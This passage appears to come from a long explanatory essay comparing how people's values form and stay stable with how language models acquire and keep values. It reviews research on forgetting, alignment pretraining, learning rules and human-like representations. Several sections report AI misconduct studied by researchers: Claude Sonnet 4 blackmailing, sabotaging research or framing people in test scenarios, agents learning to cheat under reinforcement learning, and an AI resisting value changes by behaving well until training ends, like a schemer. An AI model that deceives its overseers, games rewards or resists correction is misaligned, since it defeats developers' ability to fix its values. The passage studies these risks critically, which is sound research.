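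To deliberately resist changes to its values, a learner needs a world model that lets it predict its own future values, but it doesn't need any particular way of changing synapses. The surveys provide little direct evidence of how much of the stability in adult values this resistance explains, because they don't record which influences people avoided or why.

### What carries over to AI

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes today's models as largely static after deployment. A model with frozen weights keeps its dispositions without hardening, replay or a steady source of reward, though its behaviour can still vary with the prompt. The explanations for stable adult values become relevant when developers train a model further, or if they build one that learns continually from its work.

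Rank order can stay the same while the average changes. Suppose a company has 50 copies of an honest model, some slightly more honest than others, and each copy learns from its own customers. If every copy becomes less honest by the same amount, their rank-order stability will be perfect even though all of them are worse. To detect the decline, developers would have to test each copy on the same few hundred choices before and after the new training and compare its conduct with a fixed standard.

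Engineers can imitate hardening without giving up backpropagation. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

E = E_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered before and leaves the rest free to change. Gradient routing, which confines what the model learns from certain data to chosen weights, is another way to limit how much new training disrupts earlier learning.

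#### Learning from one's own answers

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the choice of training method can also protect old abilities. They trained copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and others by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward for success and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same level of new skill. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tests nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most steeply in the mathematics experiment, where even small gains came with a large loss.

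The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. If p(y) is the probability of an answer y before training and q(y) the probability afterwards, the distance for one question is

D = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

To study this more closely, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, and accepted any digit of the right kind as an answer. Suppose the network sees an even digit and could end up with either of two sets of probabilities:

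| Answer | Before training | After training, close to the original | After training, far from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| "2" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| "7" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distance D | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Both trained versions are right 99% of the time. A network that learns "on-policy", from its own current answers, tends towards the closer version, because it mostly answers "4" and is rewarded for it, so training doesn't push it towards "2". Training on a teacher's examples that label every even digit "2" moves it to the more distant version. In the small network, a curve based on D accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot of its earlier training in recognising clothes. In the language models the figure was 71%. The size of the weight changes and the number of weights that changed predicted forgetting less reliably.

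When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a network on correct labels that were as close as possible to its original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same result as reinforcement learning itself. This supports the sceptics, since the answers the network was trained on mattered more than the training method. But all of these methods used backpropagation. In the experiment by Abdi and colleagues, evolution strategies, which don't use backpropagation, caused more forgetting than GRPO, even though both score a model's own answers.

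#### Conduct as well as skill

The older tests included TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and IFEval, which checks whether it follows instructions exactly. These come closest to testing conduct. None of the tests measured whether the model still refused dangerous requests or stayed honest when lying would help its employer. A model could keep its score on TruthfulQA and still start lying to customers, because knowing that a claim is false doesn't stop a model from making it.

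Staying close to the original model also can't protect good conduct if the new task rewards bad conduct. OpenAI's agents learned to cheat through on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own actions. This is the kind of training that preserved old abilities well in these experiments. It seems to preserve behavior that the new reward neither encourages nor discourages.

Developers can imitate replay by mixing examples of honest answers and refusals into all later training. As in the two-weight network, this protects only the behavior the examples cover. If the examples contain only blunt requests for help with a crime, the model might keep refusing those while becoming more willing to help with disguised ones. A person's replay draws on a lifetime of situations, including many that nobody would think to put in a dataset.

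A reward model that stays active while the AI learns is partly like a steady reward. It could pull the AI back after each bad week, as long as the AI couldn't alter it or learn to earn high reward by only appearing to behave well. Developers and users normally choose a model's surroundings, but an agent that picked its own tasks and learned from them could, like the students, end up in places where its existing values are rarely challenged.

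### Stability preserves bad values too

Judging by the evidence from Australia, a person who prizes wealth and power above almost everything will probably still do so two years later. But Dutch Millennials could become more benevolent only because their values had not yet settled. A method that fixed their values in 2008 would have kept their benevolence at the lower level.

Developers face the same trade-off. On-policy learning keeps a model close to what it was, so it also preserves any habit of flattering users that the new reward doesn't discourage. Hardening has the same drawback, because elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to whichever weights mattered before, whether they support honesty or flattery. Rehearsal is more selective because developers can leave out examples of conduct they want the model to lose, but that alone won't remove the habit.

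Deliberate resistance is the most dangerous of these to copy. Parents are usually glad when a daughter refuses to let her friends talk her into stealing. But an AI that protected its values from its developers like this would also protect any mistakes in those values, and it might do so by behaving well until training ended, like Carlsmith's schemer. If developers made such a model's weights resistant to change because it had passed every test of honesty, they would make its hidden goal harder to remove.

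## Early upbringing and late moral teaching compared with pretraining and post-training

In the Dutch surveys, the youngest adults' values changed most. This fits a common belief that character forms early and then changes little. People sometimes compare a language model's pretraining to an upbringing and its post-training to a short ethics course for an adult. If the comparison holds, developers who want a model to have good values should worry most about what it learns first.

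### What the analogy claims

An exact version has two premises:

1. Early learning builds the concepts and dispositions that a learner has to work with.
2. Later teaching can make some of these more influential, but it can't add new ones.

For example, a teenager who never learned to notice distress could memorize a rule against cruelty and still not see when it applies.

In language models the second premise has a mathematical form. Developers often reward good answers while penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If p(y) is the probability of an answer y before this training and R(y) is its reward, the best compromise is

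q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

where q(y) is the new probability and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

Suppose two models take the sales assistant's job. Before post-training, one tells customers about a defect 30% of the time and the other 0.3%. A reward that multiplies the odds of honesty by 20 brings the first model to 90% honesty but the second only to 6%. A reward that multiplies the odds by 10,000 brings both above 96%. Because a language model gives almost every answer some probability, post-training that "can only select" among existing answers can still make a rare one common. Early training therefore determines how much later training a value needs, but rarely prevents the model from acquiring it.

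### Where the analogy breaks down

A baby's actions have consequences from the start, such as whether someone comes when it cries. A model in pretraining only predicts text that people have written, and it isn't rewarded for its own actions until post-training. In this respect, post-training is more like an upbringing than pretraining is.

A model also learns moral theory before it practices applying it, whereas a child practices first. And a child grows up as one person, while pretraining prepares a model to continue the words of many different people, both good and dishonest. Much of post-training consists of settling which character the model will adopt when it answers.

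### Neglected children in Bucharest

Children from kind and unkind homes also differ in their genes and family income, so comparing them can't show what early care does. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project solved this problem by assigning care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the design. Researchers recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions at an average age of 22 months and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to trained foster families. The others stayed in institutional care, though many later left. Another 72 children who had never lived in an institution served as a comparison group.

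The outcome closest to values is callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and of concern for others. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews the results at age 12, based on parents' reports. Average scores did not differ significantly between the two randomized groups, but children in the institutional-care group were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. Foster care may mainly have prevented extreme cases, or the large ratio may reflect a small number of children near the cut-off.

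The effect was stronger in boys. Boys whose caregivers had responded more to their distress at 42 months tended to be less callous at age 12. This responsiveness accounted for part of the benefit of foster care, but the caregivers' warmth did not. This fits shard theory, in which concern for others grows out of many small rewarding exchanges. However, nobody assigned responsiveness at random, and a boy who is easier to comfort may get more of it.

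The trial shows that early care can have effects ten years later, but it can't separate the effect of a child's age at placement from the effect of total time in institutions. A child who moved to a foster family at 22 months and stayed there until 12 spent at most 15% of those years in an institution, while a child who moved at six could have spent half of them there. Children placed later have therefore usually had more neglect as well as later help. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* directly measures the share of time children spent in institutions, which ranged from 4% to 100% at about age 12. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, which followed the children to 16, examined both age at placement and time in institutions. But the trial randomized only who got foster care. To separate the two effects, researchers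 would have had to randomize the age of placement too, which would have meant deliberately leaving some children in neglect for longer.

### Damage to the developing brain

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, contributes to the emotions involved in moral judgement. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two patients, reported by Anderson and colleagues in 1999, who had damage to this region before age ten. At 20 and 23, they lacked empathy and behaved amorally. The review also cites two studies in which earlier brain damage led to milder problems with thinking but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. Taber-Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the risk to moral development depends on when the injury occurs as well as where.

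Adults who suffer damage to the same region also change. According to *How does morality work in the brain?*, they are more likely to approve of utilitarian answers to hard personal dilemmas, such as harming one person to save several. They also have trouble representing the abstract consequences of their decisions.

Damaged prefrontal tissue doesn't recover, so a person injured at two has to both learn and live without it, while a person injured at 40 learned with the region intact. Comparing the two suggests that the region helps people acquire values as well as act on them. The comparison doesn't establish that moral learning has a window that closes in childhood, because it can't show what would happen if the region started working at 20. The evidence also comes from very few people. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, a case report on a man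 who became impulsive and disinhibited after a childhood injury, notes that such problems may appear only later, when social demands increase. Tests at age six might therefore have found little wrong with these patients.

### Moral lessons that come late

There is less evidence about teaching values to older people. The review of callousness in children from alternative care describes a trial of compassion training for adolescents in foster care, whose average age was 14.7. The training consisted of six weeks of group sessions meant to develop empathy and acceptance of others. Afterwards, the participants did not differ significantly from adolescents on the waiting list in callousness or any other psychosocial measure. The earlier surveys of psychology students and police recruits also found that professional training did little to shift people's values towards those of their profession.

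These results don't show that values are fixed by adolescence. The compassion course lasted six weeks, a tiny fraction of 14 years, and a course doesn't change a person's home, friends or incentives. When Poles moved to Britain and almost everything around them changed, some of their values shifted within 18 months. A fair comparison with early care would need a late intervention of similar length and intensity.

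### Putting values into pretraining

Developers can vary a model's early training much more freely than researchers can vary a child's upbringing. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, built human preferences into pretraining itself. With models of about 100 million weights, this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages before training on them. Under one set of instructions, it rewrote them as conversations in which a parent explains to a middle-school child why certain ideas are troubling. The model being trained then learns about the ideas together with the objections to them.

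Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's conduct depends on what it has read about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of the models also received synthetic papers, news articles and stories about AI systems that behaved well or badly, amounting to about 1% of their training text. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios had matching documents in the synthetic data and others did not:

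| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explain why it refuses.

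*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on sheltering a model from harmful data. Models trained only on safe medical text still learned enough to answer harmful medical questions, and simple attacks could elicit those answers. This result concerns the models' ability to answer, not their willingness, but it means that a model trained only on safe data still needs some disposition to refuse.

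#### A less encouraging result

Answering two-choice questions is very different from real conduct. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same synthetic documents on models the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models on about 340 million tokens of these documents and then trained them to reason, with no safety training. On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the order Tice and colleagues would predict, though the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, models trained on good examples mostly scored about the same as those trained on bad ones. On tasks where the model acts on its own, neither kind differed significantly on average from a model that had seen no such documents.

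Even the documents about bad AI systems sometimes improved conduct. Tice and colleagues had also found that, after post-training, their model trained with bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. OpenAI suggests that such documents may make misbehaviour stand out more to a model, so that it later learns good conduct more efficiently. If that is right, early exposure to bad examples affects a model's ability to recognize misbehaviour more than it affects the model's preferences.

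Geodesic Research, which published *Alignment Pretraining*, now accepts that the method is not a complete answer once a model goes through production post-training. The results disagree less than they seem to, because in both experiments early text changed choices in similar scenarios. OpenAI found that this effect faded as situations became less similar and the model went through more reinforcement learning.

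### How easily later training undoes post-training

If post-training only selects among existing dispositions, further training might quickly select different ones. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared training a model one step forward in its post-training with training it one step back. The step back had a lower training loss in every model and dataset they tried. They interpret this as a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. The lower loss is only indirect evidence of that tendency, since the earlier model's answers might be easier to predict.

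They also reported that models with more post-training on good examples deteriorated faster when trained on bad ones. But a model that starts out better has more room to get worse, so a fair test needs models that start out equally good.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran such a test in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They copied a billion-weight model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety data made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All the copies then had the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, the web and safety copies refused about equally often.

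The next stage trained the copies to give answers that people tend to prefer and did not target safety. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety copy's by 24.0. Even training to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered the web copy's rate by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. Refusal was therefore fragile in both copies, but the text each copy had trained on earlier affected how fragile it was, and tests before the last stage didn't show this effect.

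The disposition that survived in the safety copy looks more like a habit of refusing than a concern about harm that distinguishes good requests from bad ones. The copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Another copy, trained on prose about values and the rules AI systems should follow, gained almost no protection overall.

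Some late training barely changes a model's values because its data have little to do with them. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions during post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning established them. Later training on people's preferences hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express similar values. When the answers differed more in the values they expressed, preference training could override the earlier positions. A training stage can therefore seem decisive merely because later data don't favor different values.

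### Teaching a model why

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from teaching Claude mainly through demonstrations of good behaviour. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company replaced a simpler list of rules with a new "constitution" in January 2026. Anthropic says it explains the reasons for its intentions in the document because this makes training more likely to cultivate good values.

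*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments behind this approach. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also contained thoughtful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

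The researchers then tried examples much less similar to the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the closer examples, and the model also did better on a broader test of conduct. If Claude had learned only to avoid blackmail in stories that looked like the test, training on advice should have helped much less.

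The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers told the model that wrote the better answers to be transparent, follow norms and defer to people, so those answers may have differed in more than their explanations. The quality of the writing also mattered. When Claude didn't revise its answers to fit the constitution, the advice reduced bad conduct only to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AI characters, before any chat training. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it was an easier test than Lu and colleagues' training on arithmetic, which did not reward good conduct.

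Another result supports the idea that post-training selects a character. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Its better conduct seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character. People may also behave differently when playing a part, but few honest people would blackmail a colleague because they were called by another name.

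### Order, quantity or a closing window

An early lesson could have a lasting advantage for several reasons. Later learning could build on it, so its position would matter even if the amount of teaching stayed the same. Early training could also dominate because there is much more of it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains elasticity this way, arguing that pretraining data influence the model more because they vastly outweigh post-training data. Finally, the learner could lose plasticity, the capacity to change, so that the same lesson has less effect later.

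To isolate the effect of order, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, gave small models one pass through the same set of texts about music and varied how much of it came during pretraining and how much during post-training. They then trained the models on chemistry. Models that saw more of the music texts during pretraining did worse on music immediately after post-training but remembered it better after the chemistry training. Splitting the texts between the two stages worked best. The experiment found an advantage for early exposure, but it tested a skill rather than values. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise advises developers to add specialist material as early as possible.

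Lu and colleagues tested the effect of training order with safety text and found the opposite pattern. They trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Later training reduced refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. Both texts came after 49 billion other tokens, so neither was early in the way that infancy is. But the result rules out a general law that what is learned first lasts longest.

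Late text also worked well in Tice and colleagues' experiment. After post-training, models that had seen good examples throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for a model that had seen about a tenth as much of this text, only at the very end. Neither the quantity of text nor an early sensitive period that later closes can explain why the small, late dose worked so well.

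In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that the best time to start adding safety material depended on how the model would later generate its answers. They compared starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, models that started after 20% or 60% were generally safest, even though those that had safety material from the start had seen more of it. With a method that discards continuations the model itself flags as unsafe, adding the material from the start worked best.

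Quantity still matters in some conditions. Lu and colleagues also varied the size of the final batch of text and the amount of training before it:

| Tokens before the final batch | Final batch | Final batch relative to earlier training | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4,001 billion | 500 million | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |
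| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | A clear effect |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | Almost none |

The simplest explanation is that the effect depends on the batch's share of all training. But the first three rows would look the same if models lost plasticity as they trained, and the last two would look the same if 5 million tokens were too few to teach anything. Testing a batch of 40 billion tokens after 4,001 billion would help to distinguish these explanations. If the effect depends on share, that batch should work about as well as the batch of 500 million tokens did after 49 billion.

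#### Whether networks have critical periods

Language is a cleaner test of whether learning has a critical period. People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood. Adults who emigrate seldom lose their first language completely, but children can. Some people born in Korea and adopted in France no longer recognized Korean, even after spending up to their first eight years in Korea. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on two languages, either together or one after the other, with the same amount of each. Unlike human adults, the models learned a late second language as well as an early one or better, and they forgot the first language once training on it stopped.

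The models became humanlike in both respects when the researchers added elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changing important weights, before training on the second language. Backpropagation alone therefore doesn't close a language model's learning window, but engineers can close it while still using backpropagation.

Other networks have critical periods without such a penalty. Achille and Rovere (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found that temporarily poor input could permanently impair a skill, depending on when the poor input began and how long it lasted. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same in much simpler networks with separate pathways, like those from two eyes. The effect in these networks depended mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

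A pathway with two connections shows how depth can do this. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. One small step of gradient descent changes its output in proportion to a² + b². If good early input has raised both weights to 0.7, this sum is 0.98. If the pathway got no input and both weights are still 0.1, the sum is 0.02, so it learns 49 times more slowly from the same error. In a pathway with a single connection, the speed of learning does not depend on the strength of the weight.

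A local rule could have a similar effect. A three-factor rule, for example, changes b in proportion to the activity reaching it, which is the input multiplied by a. This activity is a seventh as strong in the neglected pathway, so b would change more slowly there too. This kind of window comes from learning through several steps in a row, which both brains and artificial networks do.

None of these experiments compared learning rules, so they can't show whether a brain-like rule would give early lessons a larger advantage. Lu and colleagues' reversed-order experiment would be a good starting point, because the content and quantity are already equal. Researchers could repeat it with evolution strategies in place of backpropagation for the arithmetic stage, and check whether the copy that was trained on the safety text last still kept more of its refusals.

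## Do brain-like learning rules and representations generalize more robustly?

Researchers have compared brain-like learning rules with backpropagation, but on simpler abilities than refusing harmful requests. Other researchers keep backpropagation and make the network more human-like in another way, such as how it represents the world or what data it gets early in training. A network can be brain-like in one of these respects and not in the others. For example, a network trained by backpropagation can recognise objects by their shape, as people do, and one trained with a local rule can learn from data no child would see.

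### Rules that leave out part of the gradient

Recurrent networks, like those compared earlier with monkey recordings, usually learn by backpropagation through time. Brains probably can't do this. As *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains, a brain would have to keep a complete, ordered record of its past activity and work back through it. E-prop and similar local rules avoid this by using only part of the gradient.

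*Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks trained with such rules do as well on new examples. The researchers kept the data, objective and architecture the same and used three tasks: recognising handwritten digits shown piece by piece, producing a pattern over time, and judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay match. Some networks learned from the full gradient. Others used one of three rules: e-prop, a similar rule with random feedback connections, or a rule in which neurons also send chemical signals to their neighbours. For each network, the researchers calculated the generalization gap, its accuracy on the training examples minus its accuracy on new ones.

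The networks mostly learned the training examples about equally well. But on all three tasks, the local rules produced larger generalization gaps than backpropagation, and the gaps varied more from one run to the next.

Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the shape of the error surface. Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a point on a landscape whose height is the error. A solution is the bottom of a valley, and near the bottom the error is roughly

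E ≈ ½ · λ · d²

where d is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature, or how sharply the sides rise. New data have a slightly different landscape. If they move the bottom by 0.1, the error rises by 0.05 in a valley with a curvature of 10, but by 2.5 in one with a curvature of 500. Solutions in sharp valleys therefore tend to do worse on new data.

Large steps keep a network out of sharp valleys. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size. If ηλ is more than 2, every step overshoots and lands farther away, so the network leaves the valley. A local rule follows an approximate gradient

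ĝ = ρg + e

where g is the true gradient, ρ is the share of it that the rule captures, and e is an error at right angles to it. If e doesn't point up the steep sides, the distance now changes by a factor of (1 − ρηλ), and a valley has to be 1/ρ times as sharp before the network leaves it. In these experiments ρ was between about 0.02 and 0.3, so at the same step size a local rule could settle in valleys 3 to 50 times as sharp. Liu and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for a simplified case with one output and one training example.

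A larger step size doesn't solve the problem, because it also enlarges e. Scaling up e-prop's steps to match backpropagation's progress quickly made training unstable.

They also did the reverse, shortening backpropagation's steps to match e-prop's progress along the gradient. The networks then settled in similarly sharp valleys and generalized worse. So the weakness seems to come from short steps, and an engineer could produce it in an ordinary network by choosing a small step size. A brain might avoid it by learning in large steps at first and smaller ones later. Liu and colleagues suggest that serotonin neurons could help arrange this. They also stress that curvature explains only part of the variation in generalization.

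Backpropagation through time doesn't always generalize better than other learning methods, either. In *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning*, networks learned to trace a curve in pictures with one distracting curve and were then tested on pictures with ten. Networks trained with RELEARNN, which uses a second network to carry the credit signal, did about as well with ten distractors as with one, while those trained by backpropagation through time did significantly worse. This test is closer to the question about values because the new pictures differ systematically from the training pictures.

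### Letting activity settle before the weights change

The story of the bear that couldn't hear the river comes from a theory with the opposite implication for brain-like rules. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call the theory prospective configuration. The network first holds its input and the correct output fixed. The units in between then adjust their activity x to reduce an "energy" E, which adds up the mismatches between each unit's activity and what its neighbours predict:

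Δx = −γ · ∂E/∂x

Here γ sets the speed of settling. Only when the activity has settled do the weights change to reduce the remaining mismatches:

Δw = −α · ∂E/∂w

Each mismatch involves only connected units, so the rule is local.

A tiny bear brain shows the effect. Suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden unit, which produces the expectations of sound and smell, and all three weights are 1. The bear hears nothing but smells fish, so the correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation reduces the weight into the hidden unit, which also weakens the expectation of smell. In prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity first falls from 1 to 2/3. The predicted smell is now too weak, so the rule strengthens the connection to smell as it weakens the others. With step sizes chosen to reduce the expected sound by about the same amount, one update gives:

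| | Weight from sight to hidden unit | Weight to sound | Weight to smell | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Backpropagation would correct the smell in later updates, but an animal may have to act before then.

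Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with backpropagation on larger problems. Their prospective configuration networks give the same answers as ordinary networks with the same weights, and they chose the best step size for each method separately. In a 15-layer image classifier, the error fell faster with prospective configuration, and the advantage grew with depth. When networks alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, those using prospective configuration forgot less of one set while learning the other. They also did better with few examples, on a standard set of small colour photographs, and on three classic reinforcement learning tasks. The advantage was especially large when the researchers regularly shuffled what some of the labels meant.

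These tasks are small compared with training a language model. Prospective configuration also helped most when the network updated its weights after every example. Backpropagation does much better when it averages over many examples, as developers do when they train language models, so the advantage might shrink in language model training. Settling is also slow on present computers, as Yuhang Song told Oxford University. However, Song and colleagues cite a newer version that changes the weights during settling and is about as fast as backpropagation.

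A learning rule can learn faster and with less interference than backpropagation and still reach the same solution. In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) prove that networks trained by prospective configuration converge to critical points of backpropagation's error, where the gradient is zero. They conclude that these networks can in theory generalize as well as those trained by backpropagation. But the two methods could reach different critical points. In the two-weight network described earlier, the weights (2, 1) and (2.5, 0) are both critical points, but they give different outputs for the input (0, 1).

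#### Lessons that reach an absent situation

Prospective configuration can also carry what is learned in one situation over to others more than backpropagation does. Song and colleagues modelled an experiment in which people moved a stick towards a target while something pushed it off course. The push went in opposite directions on blue and red backgrounds. In one later trial, the push previously paired with blue came with a red background. Afterwards, people moved differently on a blue background, although they hadn't seen blue in that trial.

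A small network reproduced this with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation. Under prospective configuration, the push reactivated the hidden unit for the blue situation, so the network learned about that situation too. In a second experiment, brain scans suggested that when one of two options went unrewarded, people raised their estimate of the other's value. Again, only prospective configuration reproduced the result.

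The same rule preserved the bear's expectation of smell and carried a lesson from red trials over to blue ones. How far a lesson spreads depends partly on what the learner infers about its situation. If people learn morally in a similar way, scolding a child for one lie might change her conduct wherever she thinks she is in the same kind of situation. But experiments on arm movements and gambling are only weak evidence that moral learning works this way.

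E-prop and prospective configuration are both local rules, but e-prop generalized worse than backpropagation, while prospective configuration often learned better than it. Neuroscientists haven't settled which rule the brain uses, so the label "brain-like" is little help in predicting how a rule will generalize.

### Seeing like an infant first

Newborn babies see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this without changing the learning rule. They used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to process a network's training pictures. Early pictures were blurred, lacked faint detail and had little colour, and these limits eased during training. In one version, each pass through the pictures represented two months of life. They tested every network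 on sharp pictures.

The main question was whether a network recognises objects by shape or by surface texture. A test picture might show the outline of an aeroplane filled with elephant skin. Adults go by shape about 96% of the time, while ordinary networks usually do so 20–40% of the time. Training with infant-like vision on 1.5 million pictures raised the share of shape-based answers from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The setting that produced 70% also raised ordinary accuracy from 63% to 65%, but one that produced 83% reduced it by 4.3 percentage points.

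The infant-trained networks were also about twice as accurate as ordinary networks on pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather. They did better against adversarial attacks too, which are small changes to a picture designed to cause mistakes. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. Networks trained specifically to resist such attacks coped well with related ones, but were only about half as accurate as the infant-trained network under one kind of random noise.

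Contrast mattered more than blur. Networks trained with only the change in contrast relied on shape 73% of the time, compared with 41% for those trained with only the change in sharpness. Networks relied less on shape when the researchers presented the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in shuffled order. Most of the results come from one trained network per condition, but the increase in shape bias appeared in eight other architectures and three sets of pictures.

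This result favours the sceptics, because changing the early training data made the networks more like people without any change to the learning rule. The experiment didn't test whether a local rule would strengthen or weaken the effect of the infant-like pictures.

Lu and colleagues also found that success on one test of human-like vision may not carry over to another. Networks trained on pictures with artificially altered textures scored well on the test with conflicting shapes and textures. But one of these networks found only 14% of simple shapes hidden in complex scenes, compared with 36% for the best infant-trained network. Developers who test values face a similar risk, since a model could pass a familiar test of honesty without having the broader disposition it was meant to detect.

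### Human-like similarities and judgements of value

A network can also represent things as similar or different much as people do. This doesn't require a brain-like learning rule, as the comparison of e-prop and backpropagation with monkey recordings showed. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) cites earlier work in which models with human-like representations often learned better from few examples and were more robust to attacks and unfamiliar data. It then tests whether such representations help a system learn what people value.

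In their motivating example, a robot steals candy and its owner penalises it. The owner hopes the robot will now avoid worse acts without having to try them. In the simplest version of their mathematics, with one rated action x and one new action x′, the predicted rating is

ŷ(x′) = k(x′, x) · y(x)

where y is the rating above or below neutral and k is how similar the learner thinks the two actions are. Suppose stealing candy gets −40. A learner that gives stealing money a similarity of 0.9 predicts −36 and avoids it. One that gives it 0.1 predicts −4 and may try it. Similarity does the same work here as overlap did in the formulas for how far a lesson spreads.

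Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. They asked 200 people to judge how similar pairs of actions were and another 200 to rate the actions on ten scales, including honesty, fairness and compassion. Simple learning programs used fixed similarities from 20 language models. Each program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with people's ratings as its reward, and then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

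Programs whose similarities were closer to people's generally chose better among the new actions. The rank correlation between closeness and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The programs' results also improved as the researchers moved the models' similarities step by step towards the human ones, so the correlation probably isn't just due to better models having both more human-like similarities and better results.

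As a control, the researchers replaced human similarities with ones based only on the length of each description. The results on the new actions were:

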